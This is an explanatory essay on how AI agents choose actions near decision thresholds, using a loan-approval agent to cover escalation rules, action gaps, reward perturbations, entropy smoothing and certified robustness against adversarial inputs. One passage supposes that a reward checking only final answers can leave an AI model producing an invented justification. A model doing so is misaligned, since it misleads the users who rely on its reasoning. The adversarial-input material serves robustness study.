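# When an AI System's Choice Is Close: Sensitivity near Decision Thresholds and How to Inspect the Assumptions Behind It

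## How an AI system chooses an action, and where the choice can flip

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as sending a message or approving a payment, as well as producing text or predictions. Many agents choose the option with the highest score or check one number against a cut-off. A tiny numerical difference between two nearly identical situations can therefore lead to different actions, and the action itself doesn't show how close the comparison was. Research on this sensitivity comes from reinforcement learning, the statistics of classification and, more recently, tests of language models.

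### An agent that must act or escalate

Suppose an agent reads a loan application and predicts that the lender would approve it. The agent can act on its prediction or escalate the decision to a person. Escalating carries a loss of 1, for the person's time. Acting carries a loss of 0 if the prediction is right and R = 4 if it is wrong. The agent estimates a probability of p = 0.78 that its prediction is right.

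The expected cost of acting is p × 0 + (1 − p) × R, or R(1 − p). Escalating costs 1 whatever the prediction. The agent should therefore act when

R(1 − p) < 1, which rearranges to p > 1 − 1/R.

With R = 4, the threshold is 0.75. At p = 0.78, acting has an expected loss of 4 × 0.22 = 0.88, which is below the loss of 1 from escalating, so the agent acts. At p = 0.74, the expected loss from acting rises to 4 × 0.26 = 1.04, so the agent escalates. At exactly 0.75, the two options have the same expected loss, and the designer has to settle the tie by convention.

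This set-up comes from *Act or Escalate?* by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026). They prove that the threshold minimises expected cost as long as p is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 78% of the predictions the agent rates at 78% turn out right. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 10 and 40 dollars give the same threshold as 1 and 4.

Statisticians have known this rule since 1970 as Chow's rule, which applies to classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version in which an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. The classifier answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" if it is below c, and declines in between. Setting c = 1/R = 0.25 gives the earlier threshold of 0.75. An agent that puts the probability at 0.78 does the same thing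 as one that puts it at 0.99, because both are above the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that declining is worth considering only if its loss is low enough. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so the agent never gains by escalating if R is 2 or less.

The threshold of 0.75 assumes, among other things, that the agent's probabilities are calibrated. An agent that overstates its probability by 0.05 will act when it reports 0.78, but the true probability is 0.73 and the true expected cost of acting is 1.08, so it should have escalated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju express this as a shift in the threshold, where an agent that overstates by μ behaves as if its cut-off on the true probability were 0.75 − μ. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* calls Chow's rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as an agent's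 usually are in practice.

The derivation also takes the person to be always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that condition, for a junior agent that can pass a task up to a senior one. If the helper is right with probability q, escalating costs 1 + R(1 − q), and the threshold becomes q − 1/R. With q = 0.95 it falls to 0.70. The agent at p = 0.74, which escalated a moment ago, should now act: acting costs 1.04 in expectation and asking a fallible helper costs 1.20. (If the agent must also pay for the remaining steps of the task, the threshold goes back up, because finishing alone is no longer free.)

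### Three forms of choice

The rule p > 0.75 is a threshold on one number. An agent makes the same choice if it scores escalating at −1 and acting at −R(1 − p), then takes the option with the higher score. At p = 0.78 the scores are −1 and −0.88, so the agent acts. Taking the highest score also works with more than two options, for instance when the agent may approve, decline, ask the applicant for another document or escalate.

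Scores are harder to compute when an action affects what happens next. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually describes such problems as a Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out its parts: states, which are the situations the agent can be in; actions; the probability of each next state given the present state and action; a reward at each step; and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. A policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The value of a state s under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

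V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy, which makes it a natural score for comparing actions. The best achievable Q-value assumes that the agent will also choose the best action at every later step, so an action's score depends on choices the agent has not made yet.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much weight an agent gives to future rewards. At γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, and at γ = 0.9 after about 7. Changing γ alone can change which action the agent chooses. For example, an agent might have to choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 0.70, so the agent takes the 1, but at γ = 0.95 it is worth 1.20, so the agent waits.

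An agent that takes the highest-scoring action in every state acts greedily. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes this for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience. Many agents follow an ε-greedy policy while they learn, taking the highest-scoring action with probability 1 − ε and a random one otherwise. Anyone who tests such an agent for sensitivity has to separate this deliberate randomness from changes caused by a perturbation.

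An agent can also choose under a constraint, taking the highest-scoring action among those that satisfy a limit. Suppose the lender forbids automatic decisions with more than a 20% chance of error. At p = 0.78 the chance of error is 22%, so the agent must escalate, even though acting still has the lower expected cost. If the lender raises the limit to 25%, the agent acts.

The standard model for this in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines it as a problem in which the agent maximises expected total reward while keeping each expected total cost at or below its limit. Because the limits apply to these totals rather than to single actions, whether a risky action is acceptable depends on what the policy does elsewhere.

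A penalty in the reward discourages an action without ruling it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that loses 100 points for a collision but may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more than 100 points by doing so.

Each of these rules divides the possible situations into regions, one for each action. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (Pokou, 2026) defines the decision boundary between two actions as the set of points where their regions meet. If the scores vary smoothly, the two actions tie for best there. In the loan example, the situations form a line from p = 0 to p = 1, and the boundary is the single point 0.75. If the cost of an error also differs from loan to loan, the boundary is the curve R(1 − p) = 1, which passes through p = 0.5 at R = 2 and p = 0.9 at R = 10. A constraint adds another kind of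 boundary, where the better action stops being permitted even though its score may be well above the next one's.

### How a language model picks a tool call

Language models now send messages, schedule meetings and issue refunds by calling tools (*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, 2026). As *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes, the model writes each tool call as structured text that names the tool and its arguments, and the surrounding system then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

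A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a number called a logit, zᵢ, for every token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, giving token i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The system may then sample, drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, or decode greedily, always taking the token with the highest logit (a setting called temperature zero). If the two leading tokens have logits 0.1 apart and all others are negligible, their probabilities are about 52.5% and 47.5%. Sampling will therefore pick the second token, which greedy decoding never picks, in almost half of all runs.

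For some models, the decision to use a tool comes down to one such comparison. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3, a family of models in which a special token opens a tool call. When the model answers without reasoning first, it calls a tool if that token has the highest logit at the first position, and otherwise it replies in ordinary text. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the first token can determine the course of the whole response. The action also depends on the system around the model. In *ASA* (2026), a parser checks whether the finished text is a valid tool call, and a call with faulty syntax leads to no action.

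A language-model agent that handles loans may have no explicit p and no threshold of 0.75 written in its code. It approves a loan if the tokens for approval score higher than the alternatives. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju argue that every action still contains an escalation decision, because an agent that makes a tool call has chosen not to ask for guidance. Its behaviour therefore implies a threshold, which they estimate for real models by varying how accurate the predictions are.

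### What can be perturbed

A perturbation is a specified change to something the choice depends on, and a flip is a change of action that the perturbation causes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for stating exactly what changed and by how much, since a method may withstand changes to one component and fail under changes to another. Perturbation sizes are also not comparable across components, because noise with the same standard deviation can disturb an agent's actions mildly and its observations severely. Test results are easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time, and *AgentPerturb* (2026) perturbs four parts of an agent's task one at a time.

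For agents like the one in the loan example, it helps to distinguish perturbations to the observation, the wording, the computation, the trained model and the assumptions.

A perturbed observation gives the agent false information about the situation. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) names sensor noise and time delays as causes. In the loan case, an outdated record might show a credit score of 672 when the true score is 712. Changes to the data's format, such as a renamed field in a tool's output, also count as perturbed observations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests these changes separately from changes to the instructions.

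Rewording the instructions can flip a model's choice even when the rest of the task stays fixed. When Gong and colleagues replace "write" with "discuss" in a coding request, the model switches from calling a tool to answering in text. That flip is arguably correct, because someone who asks for a discussion may not want any code run. A flip between two phrasings with the same meaning would be harder to justify.

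A perturbed computation uses the same model and prompt but different arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore change the last digits of a logit, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this may be enough to change the top token when two scores are close. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, because it removes the randomness of sampling but does not guarantee identical logits (*Inference for Reasoning Models*, 2026). *Greedy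 Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) notes that servers may also run the same model in different number formats, such as BF16 and FP16, which both use 16 bits but round differently.

A company can change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, or by replacing it with a larger model from the same family. Even if the application and prompt stay the same, the new model may escalate at a different point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju study both changes.

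Assumptions are the costs, probabilities and limits that go into the rule. If a wrong approval costs 5 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 0.80, and the agent at p = 0.78 escalates. Errors of this size are hard to rule out because people can often describe costs only in words such as "hard to undo", as *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) observes about voice assistants. The same paper shows how a probability can rest on further assumptions. A voice assistant has to judge correctly whether the speaker was addressing it, who was speaking and what they said. If it is 95% confident in each judgment and treats the three as independent, it should be about 86% confident overall. A text agent takes the first two for granted and would report 95%. At R = 10 the threshold is 0.90, so the text agent acts and the voice assistant escalates.

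In the loan example, p is 0.78 and the threshold is 0.75. A new observation, prompt, rounding order or model changes p, and a new cost changes the threshold. Either change can flip the action on its own. The effect of a new cost can be calculated from the formula, but finding how much p changes requires testing the system.

Four questions follow for the agent at p = 0.78:

- How easily does its action flip? It sits 0.03 above the threshold, which is a comfortable distance only if rewording the application or swapping the model moves p by less than that.
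- What would a flip cost? Acting is ahead by 0.12 in expected cost, a difference known as the action gap, although any single wrong approval costs 4.
- Which assumption does the choice depend on most: the cost of an error, the cost of escalating, the agent's confidence, or the reliability of the person it would ask?
- When is the choice robust enough for the agent to act without asking?

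## The gap between the two best actions, and what a flip costs

The action gap is the score of an agent's best action minus the score of its second best in the same situation. For the loan agent with R = 4, the gap is 4 times the distance between p and the threshold of 0.75, so it is 0.04 at p = 0.76, 0.12 at p = 0.78, and 0.96 at p = 0.99.

The gap between the two best actions limits how much error the agent can make before its choice changes, and it also measures the value lost by a single wrong choice. In the loan example, a choice that a small error can flip also loses little when it flips, as long as the agent's costs are right. When the costs are wrong, and in some other cases, a small error can flip the choice and lose a lot.

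### How much error a choice can absorb

Suppose each score is wrong by at most e. The best action's score can then fall by at most e and a rival's can rise by at most e, so the lead over that rival shrinks by at most 2e. The best action can therefore flip only where the action gap is 2e or less.

If each score can shift by up to e = 0.05, acting's lead over escalating shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02 at worst, and the loan agent still acts. With e = 0.07, the score for acting could fall from −0.88 to −0.95 and the score for escalating could rise from −1 to −0.93, so the agent would escalate.

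This is a worst case because it requires the two errors to go in opposite directions. Adding 5 to both scores, for example, doesn't change the choice. If the agent knows the score for escalating exactly, only the score for acting can be wrong, and it can be off by up to 0.12 instead of 0.06 before the choice flips. An error of 0.12 in that score corresponds to an error of 0.03 in p, which is the robustness radius here (the smallest change in p that flips the action). A gap below 2e means that a flip is possible but not certain.

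Pokou proves the same rule for a whole Markov decision process and calls it the boundary stability theorem. If no Q-value, in any state or for any action, is wrong by more than e, the policy's action stays the same in every state with a gap above 2e. This condition is hard to meet for an agent that learned its Q-values from experience, since its largest errors may be in states it has rarely visited.

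Pokou infers that flips must concentrate near the decision boundary, because the actions tie there when the Q-values vary smoothly. This holds in the loan example, where the gap grows with distance from 0.75, but not in general. Two actions can be almost tied across a wide region, and a small error can then flip the action throughout it. The theorem also covers only agents that take the highest-scoring action. Under a hard limit, stability depends on the slack, which is how far the action is from violating the limit.

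The rule for one case also gives a bound on the share of cases that flip. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive such a bound in *ReplayLens*, a study of agents that reuse stored records of past results. Suppose a perturbation changes the agent's stored state by an amount h, and each action's score moves by at most L times that change. A case can flip only if its gap is at most 2Lh, so the share of cases that flip is at most the share with gaps that small.

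For the loan agent, assume p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The share of loans with a gap of at most t is then t, for any t up to 1. If a perturbation moves each score by at most 0.06, it changes the gap by at most 0.12, so no more than 12% of the loans can flip.

To use the bound, a tester has to know the gaps and the size of the perturbation. Xu and colleagues note that their result provides neither for a hosted model, which users can reach only through the provider's servers. On a finite set of cases with no ties, a small enough perturbation changes the scores without changing any action. If no action flips in a test, that may only mean that the test cases had large gaps.

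### Why values move smoothly while actions jump

A score can be stable from run to run while the decision based on it changes. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026), a paper on testing how models use video evidence, describes this for a score that a system compares with zero. Two runs can rank the questions in almost the same order and still disagree about which ones score above zero, because a small change can move a score near zero to the other side. The score is the difference between two rates of changed answers. With three replays per question, it can take only seven values, and one changed answer moves it by a third. More replays give a finer score, but the paper treats whether they improve decisions as a separate question.

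Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, works out the mathematics for reinforcement learning. (This is a different Xu from the first author of *ReplayLens*.) Suppose a designer changes the reward by at most d in every state and for every action. A Q-value is the reward now plus γ times the best value at the next step. If x is the largest change in any optimal Q-value, then

x ≤ d + γx, which rearranges to x ≤ d/(1 − γ).

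Small changes in reward therefore cause limited changes in value, but the limit can be much larger than the reward change. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the optimal Q-values can shift by up to 1. By the 2e rule, only states with a gap above 2, or 200 times the reward error, are safe. With γ = 0.9, the values shift by at most 0.1, and a gap above 0.2 is enough.

These are worst cases again. To reach the full allowance, the reward errors in the future that follows one action must all raise its score, and those in the future that follows the other action must all lower its score. If both actions lead to the same next state, the later errors cancel and the difference between the two scores changes by at most 2d, or 0.02.

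The best action has no such smoothness at a tie. Xu proves that if two actions tie for best in some state, a reward change of any size, however small, can make either of them the only best action. The proof works backwards:

1. Take the original Q-values, in which actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in state s.
2. Add a small amount ε to the Q-value of a₂ in s, and nothing to that of a₁.
3. Subtract γ times the expected best next value from each new Q-value. This gives the reward function that would produce exactly those Q-values.
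4. The new reward differs from the old one by at most ε(1 + γ), which shrinks to zero along with ε.

For every positive ε the optimal agent must take a₂. If it took a₁ under the original reward, it switches to a₂ even though the reward has barely changed. Choosing at random between tied actions doesn't prevent an abrupt change, because an agent that chose each of two tied actions half the time switches to choosing one of them every time.

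The construction for exact ties also works for near-ties. If a₂ trails by 0.001, a reward change of about 0.002 is always enough to put it ahead. Xu argues that such situations are common in language generation, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and several continuations may be equally good. If long and short answers earn the same reward for being correct, a designer can make the short ones strictly better by adding a slight penalty on length.

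Xu also proves a limit on the jump. A small enough change in reward can remove actions from the set of best actions, but it can't bring in one that was clearly worse. The agent jumps between actions that the reward rates as nearly equal, although they may look very different to a user. (The theorems describe policies that are exactly optimal for their reward. Training only approximates such policies, so Xu's use of the theorems to explain the behaviour of real language models is an interpretation.)

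### Smoothing the choice with entropy

Designers can remove the jump by rewarding the agent for randomising among its actions. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and it is zero if the agent always takes the same one. Entropy regularisation adds α times the entropy to the reward at every step. The best policy then takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), which is the softmax function again, with α as the temperature.

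Under this policy, a reward change of at most d shifts at most

d / (2α(1 − γ))

of the probability from some actions to others, as Xu proves. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.01 and α = 10, that is at most 5 percentage points. With α = 1 it is 50 points, which is a weak guarantee.

In the loan example with α = 0.1, the agent acts on 40% of loans at p = 0.74, 50% at p = 0.75 and 77% at p = 0.78, so the rate rises gradually instead of jumping. With α = 0.01, the rise is almost a jump again, from 2% at p = 0.74 to more than 99.9% at p = 0.78.

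The smooth policy gives up some value. At p = 0.78 and α = 0.1, the agent escalates 23% of the loans it should have handled itself and loses 0.12 on each, an average of 0.03 per loan. Xu adds that such a policy can be less decisive and may give significant probability to flawed outputs that score nearly as high as the best.

It also lets the decision flip when nothing about the loan has changed. The probabilities of the two actions now vary smoothly, but the agent still has to choose one each time, so two runs on the same loan at p = 0.78 disagree 36% of the time. A lender that wants identical applications to get identical treatment may therefore prefer a sharp threshold.

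### The argument that close flips are harmless

If an agent's choice flips only where the scores of its two best actions are nearly equal, it seems to matter little which action it takes. This argument assumes that flips happen only when the gap between the scores is small, that a wrong choice loses no more than that gap, and that small individual losses stay small in total.

The 2e rule supports the premise about small gaps, as long as e bounds the errors. Regret measures the loss, and in a single decision it is the difference in true value between the best action and the one the agent took. If all of an agent's scores are within e of the truth, its regret is never more than 2e. The loan agent that overstates its probability by 0.05, and so acts at a true expected cost of 1.08 when it could escalate for 1, has a regret of 0.08.

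The average over many decisions can be smaller still. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far off. The theorem covers problems with two actions and assumes that small gaps are rare. The share of states with a gap between 0 and t must be at most c × t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants, and a larger ζ means fewer near-ties. If every estimated Q-value is within e of the truth, the average loss is at most

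C × c × (2e)^(1 + ζ).

The formula combines two facts. A wrong choice loses at most 2e at that step, and the agent can choose wrongly only in states with gaps of 2e or less, which make up at most c(2e)^ζ of the total. The factor C accounts for later steps and for the agent visiting different states than an optimal agent would.

If p is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the loan example has c = 1 and ζ = 1. C is also 1 because there are no later steps. If e = 0.05, at most 10% of the loans are at risk and each of those loses at most 0.10, so the average loss is at most 0.01 per loan. Halving e cuts this bound to a quarter.

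Farahmand illustrates the effect with a random walk along a chain of 500 positions, at γ = 0.95. After k rounds of computation, the error in the values shrank roughly in proportion to γ^k, and the loss in performance roughly in proportion to γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 40 rounds cut the error to about 13% of its starting size and the loss to about 2%.

The advantage is smaller when the designer knows only the average error, which is the more realistic case. In Farahmand's result for this case, with ζ = 1 and a bound on the root-mean-square error, the loss shrinks with the error to the power 4/3 instead of 2.

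Decades earlier, the psychologists v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) made a similar observation in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, describing optima as "inevitably quite flat" and analysing a yes-no decision task as an example. When an optimum is flat, a decision-maker who sets a cut-off slightly wrong loses very little.

The loan agent's average cost changes little when its threshold is slightly wrong. If p is again spread evenly, the correct threshold of 0.75 gives an average cost of 0.75 per loan. Moving the threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 changes the action on 10% of loans but raises the average cost only to 0.76.

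The flatness makes it hard to tell from results which threshold is right. A lender that tried 0.75 and 0.80 on separate groups of loans would need about 64,000 loans in each group before the expected difference in cost was twice its standard error. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) disputes the view that this "curse of insensitivity" is simply bad news. If several models perform about equally well, an organisation can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use.

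So the argument works for an agent that has roughly correct scores and makes many separate decisions with moderate stakes. But most of the support for it concerns averages, and all of that support depends on the scores being roughly correct.

### When the assumed costs are wrong

Suppose the agent assumes a loss of 4 for a wrong approval, but the true loss is 20. At p = 0.78, it still calculates that acting is better than escalating by 0.12. The true expected loss is 20 × 0.22 = 4.4 for acting and 1 for escalating, so the regret from acting is 3.4, about 28 times the gap the agent calculated.

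The 2e rule still holds here, because the score for acting was wrong by 3.52 and the rule therefore allowed a loss of up to 7.04. But the agent can't work out e from its own scores, and a small gap between two scores doesn't show that either is right.

With R = 20 the correct threshold is 0.95, so the loan at 0.78 was never a close call. It only looked like one. The agent wrongly acts on every loan between 0.75 and 0.95, which raises the average cost per loan from 0.95 to 1.75. The earlier mistake of 0.05 in the threshold cost 0.01 per loan, and this mistake of 0.20 costs 0.80, partly because every error is now five times as expensive. (At p = 0.78, acting is the better choice only while R is below about 4.5, its break-even value.)

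In this case, a perturbation that flipped the agent's choice from acting to escalating would have saved 3.4. Counting flips as errors assumes that the original action was right.

Xu's work on incomplete rewards describes the same problem in training. If a reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, sound reasoning and an invented justification can receive the same reward. A tiny change can then decide between them, even though the difference matters a lot to a user who relies on the reasoning. The argument that flips are harmless holds only if the actions are almost equal in what people care about, but the agent's scores measure only what its designer wrote down.

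### Repetition, irreversible actions, shared models and adversaries

The gap measures the loss from a single mistake followed by perfect choices. Repeating the mistake can lose more, as Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2016) show with a small example in *Increasing the Action Gap*. An agent may eat cake for an immediate reward, with a one-half chance of ending up in a permanently bad state, or decline and stay where it is. They set the rewards so that eating once and declining ever after is worse, by a small amount ε, than always declining. An agent that misjudges the scores by about ε may eat at every opportunity. It then loses ε/(1 − γ/2) in total, where γ is the discount factor, or nearly 2ε at γ = 0.99. If the wrong choice always returned the agent to the same state, the total loss would be ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at the same γ.

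If an agent checks a case repeatedly, a small chance of flipping to an irreversible action on each check can add up to a large one. Suppose the true p is 0.74, so the agent should escalate, but noise makes it act on 10% of checks. If it checks the application ten times while it waits for a reviewer, and the noise is independent each time, it has a 65% chance of acting at least once. It can still pay later if it waits, but it can't take back a payment, so the average flip rate understates the risk.

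Correct Q-values would include the value of being able to change course. An estimate of R = 4 may leave this out, for instance if it assumes that the lender can recover most of the money. Irreversibility can also prevent Farahmand's theorem from giving any guarantee. If an irreversible mistake leads the agent to states that an optimal agent would never visit, the factor C in the theorem's bound is infinite.

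Large numbers of flips cause trouble when they happen together. Suppose that 10,000 loans have p = 0.76, and a model update lowers every reported probability to 0.74, so all 10,000 now go to a person. At 0.04 per flip, the calculated loss is 400. But the loss of 1 for escalating assumes a person's time on an ordinary day. If the reviewers can handle 500 loans a day, the queue lasts 20 days, and the loss from escalating is no longer 1. Independent flips on a few loans a day would not have had this effect. The harmless-flip argument adds up the losses as if they didn't depend on one another, but they can when copies of one model all flip at once.

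An adversary breaks the assumption about which cases occur. Only 4% of ordinary loan applications may lie within 0.01 of the threshold, but an applicant who can reword and resubmit has a reason to end up just above it. An agent that is calibrated on ordinary applications may also be badly wrong about people who reworded a bad application until it reached 0.76. If nearly all of their approvals are wrong, the expected loss from acting is close to 4 and the regret is close to 3 instead of zero, even though, by the agent's own scores, the two actions differ by only 0.04.

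### Ease and cost are separate quantities

How easily an action flips depends on how far a given perturbation can move the score, while the loss from a flip depends on the true values of the two actions. Even when every score is correct, two decisions that flip equally easily can carry different losses, because the same change in p is worth more on a loan where errors are expensive. If R is correct, the gap between the values of the two actions is R times the distance between p and its threshold.

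| Loan | Change in p that flips the action | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| R = 4, p = 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.12 lost if the action flips |
| R = 100, p = 0.985 | 0.005 | 0.50 lost if the action flips |
| R assumed to be 4 but really 20, p = 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.40 lost unless the action flips |
| R assumed to be 4 but really 20, p = 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.00 lost unless the action flips |

The loan with R = 100 has a threshold of 0.99, so the agent correctly escalates it. Flipping this decision takes only a sixth of the change needed to flip the decision on the first loan, and costs four times as much. The decision on the last loan is the hardest to flip, but the agent gets it wrong every time. In a test that only perturbed the input, it would appear to be the most robust of the four.

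### Widening the gap

If small gaps cause flips, a designer might try to make the gaps larger. Bellemare and colleagues do this by changing the update rule an agent uses to learn its Q-values, so that the best action keeps its value while the values of the others fall. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors by ten as well.

One of their rules changes what a Q-value measures. If an action leads back to the same state, the rule computes the action's value as if the agent will repeat it instead of switching to the best one. In the cake example, the Q-value of eating then includes the loss from eating repeatedly, so the gap grows from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2). Another rule, based on an earlier method called advantage learning, lowers the Q-value of each inferior action at every update by a fraction α of its current distance from the best action's Q-value. (This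 α is unrelated to the temperature above.) In the long run, this divides the gap by 1 − α, so α = 0.9 makes the gap ten times as large. They prove that both rules still lead to an optimal policy when the computation is exact.

They tested advantage learning and a variant that favours repeating actions on 60 Atari games, using a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. They tuned α on five games and changed nothing in the DQN except the update rule. Advantage learning did significantly better than the original DQN on 37 games, and the variant did on 35. Each did significantly worse on one game. The median improvement in score was 8.4% for advantage learning and 9.1% for the variant. In a simulation of riding a bicycle to a goal, with values stored on a coarse grid, the ordinary rule at first produced agents that circled the goal forever. Agents trained with the gap-widening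 rule soon reached it.

These results support the idea that wider gaps protect a choice from estimation error, but they don't isolate the cause. In the game Space Invaders, where the researchers compared the learned values directly, the new rules also produced lower and more realistic value estimates. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from correcting the usual tendency to overestimate. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that widens the gap without changing the overestimation. The researchers also leave open whether their rules misidentify the best action less often than the ordinary rule does with the same amount of data. The evidence comes from the rules' inventors, and from games and simulated control rather than from agents that approve loans or call tools.

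A widened gap no longer measures regret. With α = 0.9, the loan agent's gap at p = 0.78 would grow from 0.12 to 1.2, but a wrong choice would still lose 0.12. If R is really 20, the wider gap makes the agent more likely to keep acting when it should escalate.

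## The smallest disturbance that changes the action

For the loan agent at p = 0.78, a change of 0.03 in p changes the action. Errors usually enter earlier, in the data the agent uses to compute p, such as a credit score or an income figure. A tester therefore needs to know the smallest error in these data that would change the action.

The observation is a list of numbers, s, and the perturbation is a second list, δ, which the tester adds to s. The robustness radius at s is the size of the smallest δ that makes the agent choose a different action at s + δ than at s. Unless stated otherwise, size means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in δ.

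Suppose p rises by 0.001 with each point of credit score. With R = 4, acting's lead over escalating then changes by 0.004 per point, so a change of 0.12 / 0.004 = 30 points can erase the lead of 0.12. The radius is the lead divided by the rate at which it changes.

### Dividing the gap by the steepness

The same division works with many inputs, as long as each action's score is a weighted sum of them. Let w₁ be the list of weights for the best action and w₂ the list for a rival. The best action leads by (w₁ − w₂) · s, and a perturbation changes that lead by (w₁ − w₂) · δ. For a given length of δ, the lead shrinks most when δ points directly against w₁ − w₂. It then shrinks by the length of δ times the length of w₁ − w₂, so it reaches zero at

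radius = gap / ‖w₁ − w₂‖,

where the double bars stand for length. A gap of 0.6 and a length of 2 give a radius of 0.3.

A gap of 6 and a length of 60 give a radius of 0.1. That choice has ten times the gap, but a disturbance a third as large can flip it because its lead changes much faster with the input.

With more than two actions, the smallest disturbance that changes the choice may not switch it to the second-best action. Suppose the second-best action trails by 0.6 with a length of 2, and the third-best trails by 0.8 with a length of 8. Switching to the third-best action takes a disturbance of only 0.8/8 = 0.1, while switching to the second-best takes 0.6/2 = 0.3.

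Random errors rarely point in the worst direction. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and w₁ − w₂ has an entry of plus or minus 0.02 for each pixel, so its length is 2. A perturbation of length 0.3 in the worst direction changes each pixel by 0.003 and closes the gap of 0.6. A random perturbation of the same length typically changes the gap by only about 0.006, because the effects of different pixels mostly cancel. An agent can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still have a tiny radius.

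### Searching for a flip and proving there is none

A neural network's scores change faster around some inputs than around others, so no simple formula gives the exact radius. Testers instead find upper and lower bounds. If a search finds a perturbation of length 0.5 that flips the action, the radius is at most 0.5. If a proof, called a certificate, shows that no perturbation up to length 0.2 flips the action, the radius is at least 0.2.

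Failing to find a disturbance that changes the action doesn't establish a lower bound on the size of the smallest one that does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, point out that a search can settle on a perturbation that is only the worst in its neighbourhood, and that the true worst case can be much worse.

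Their proofs use a technique called convex relaxation. A network passes numbers through many units, each of which applies a non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The technique computes which inputs each unit could receive when the observation varies within the allowed set. It then replaces the unit's function with a simpler region that contains every output the unit could produce, which makes the worst case easy to compute. The result is safe to rely on, but it may be too cautious because the region also contains outputs that can never occur.

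A small example shows how a proof can fail when no flip exists. Suppose two scores are h + 1 and h, where h is the output of a shared unit and lies between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately puts the first between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2. The ranges overlap, so the proof fails, even though the first score is always ahead by exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this particular loss by bounding the difference between the scores. They certify an action if, for every observation in the allowed set, no rival's score can exceed its own. (An agent can also use bounds of this kind while it runs, by choosing the action with the best guaranteed score.)

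### A certificate from averaging over noise

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, obtain a certificate without analysing the inside of the network. They alter the agent so that it averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation, which limits how steep the scores can be. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the network on a large set of valid states and record the lowest and highest Q-values, V_min and V_max.
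2. In the state of interest, add random noise with standard deviation σ to every input and run the network, cutting off any Q-value that falls outside the recorded range. Repeat this m times.
3. Average the results for each action. The altered agent takes the action with the highest average.
4. Allow for sampling error by taking a cautiously low estimate for the best action and a cautiously high one for the runner-up. (Wu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of m samples is likely to be from the true mean.)
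5. Rescale both estimates so that V_min becomes 0 and V_max becomes 1. Call the results u₁ and u₂, and compute the certified radius:

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(u₁) − Φ⁻¹(u₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

After averaging, moving the observation by a distance r can change Φ⁻¹(u) by at most r/σ for any action. By the 2e rule, the chosen action can therefore change only if 2r/σ is at least the difference between Φ⁻¹(u) for the top action and for the runner-up. The r/σ limit is the same for every action, so only the runner-up needs checking.

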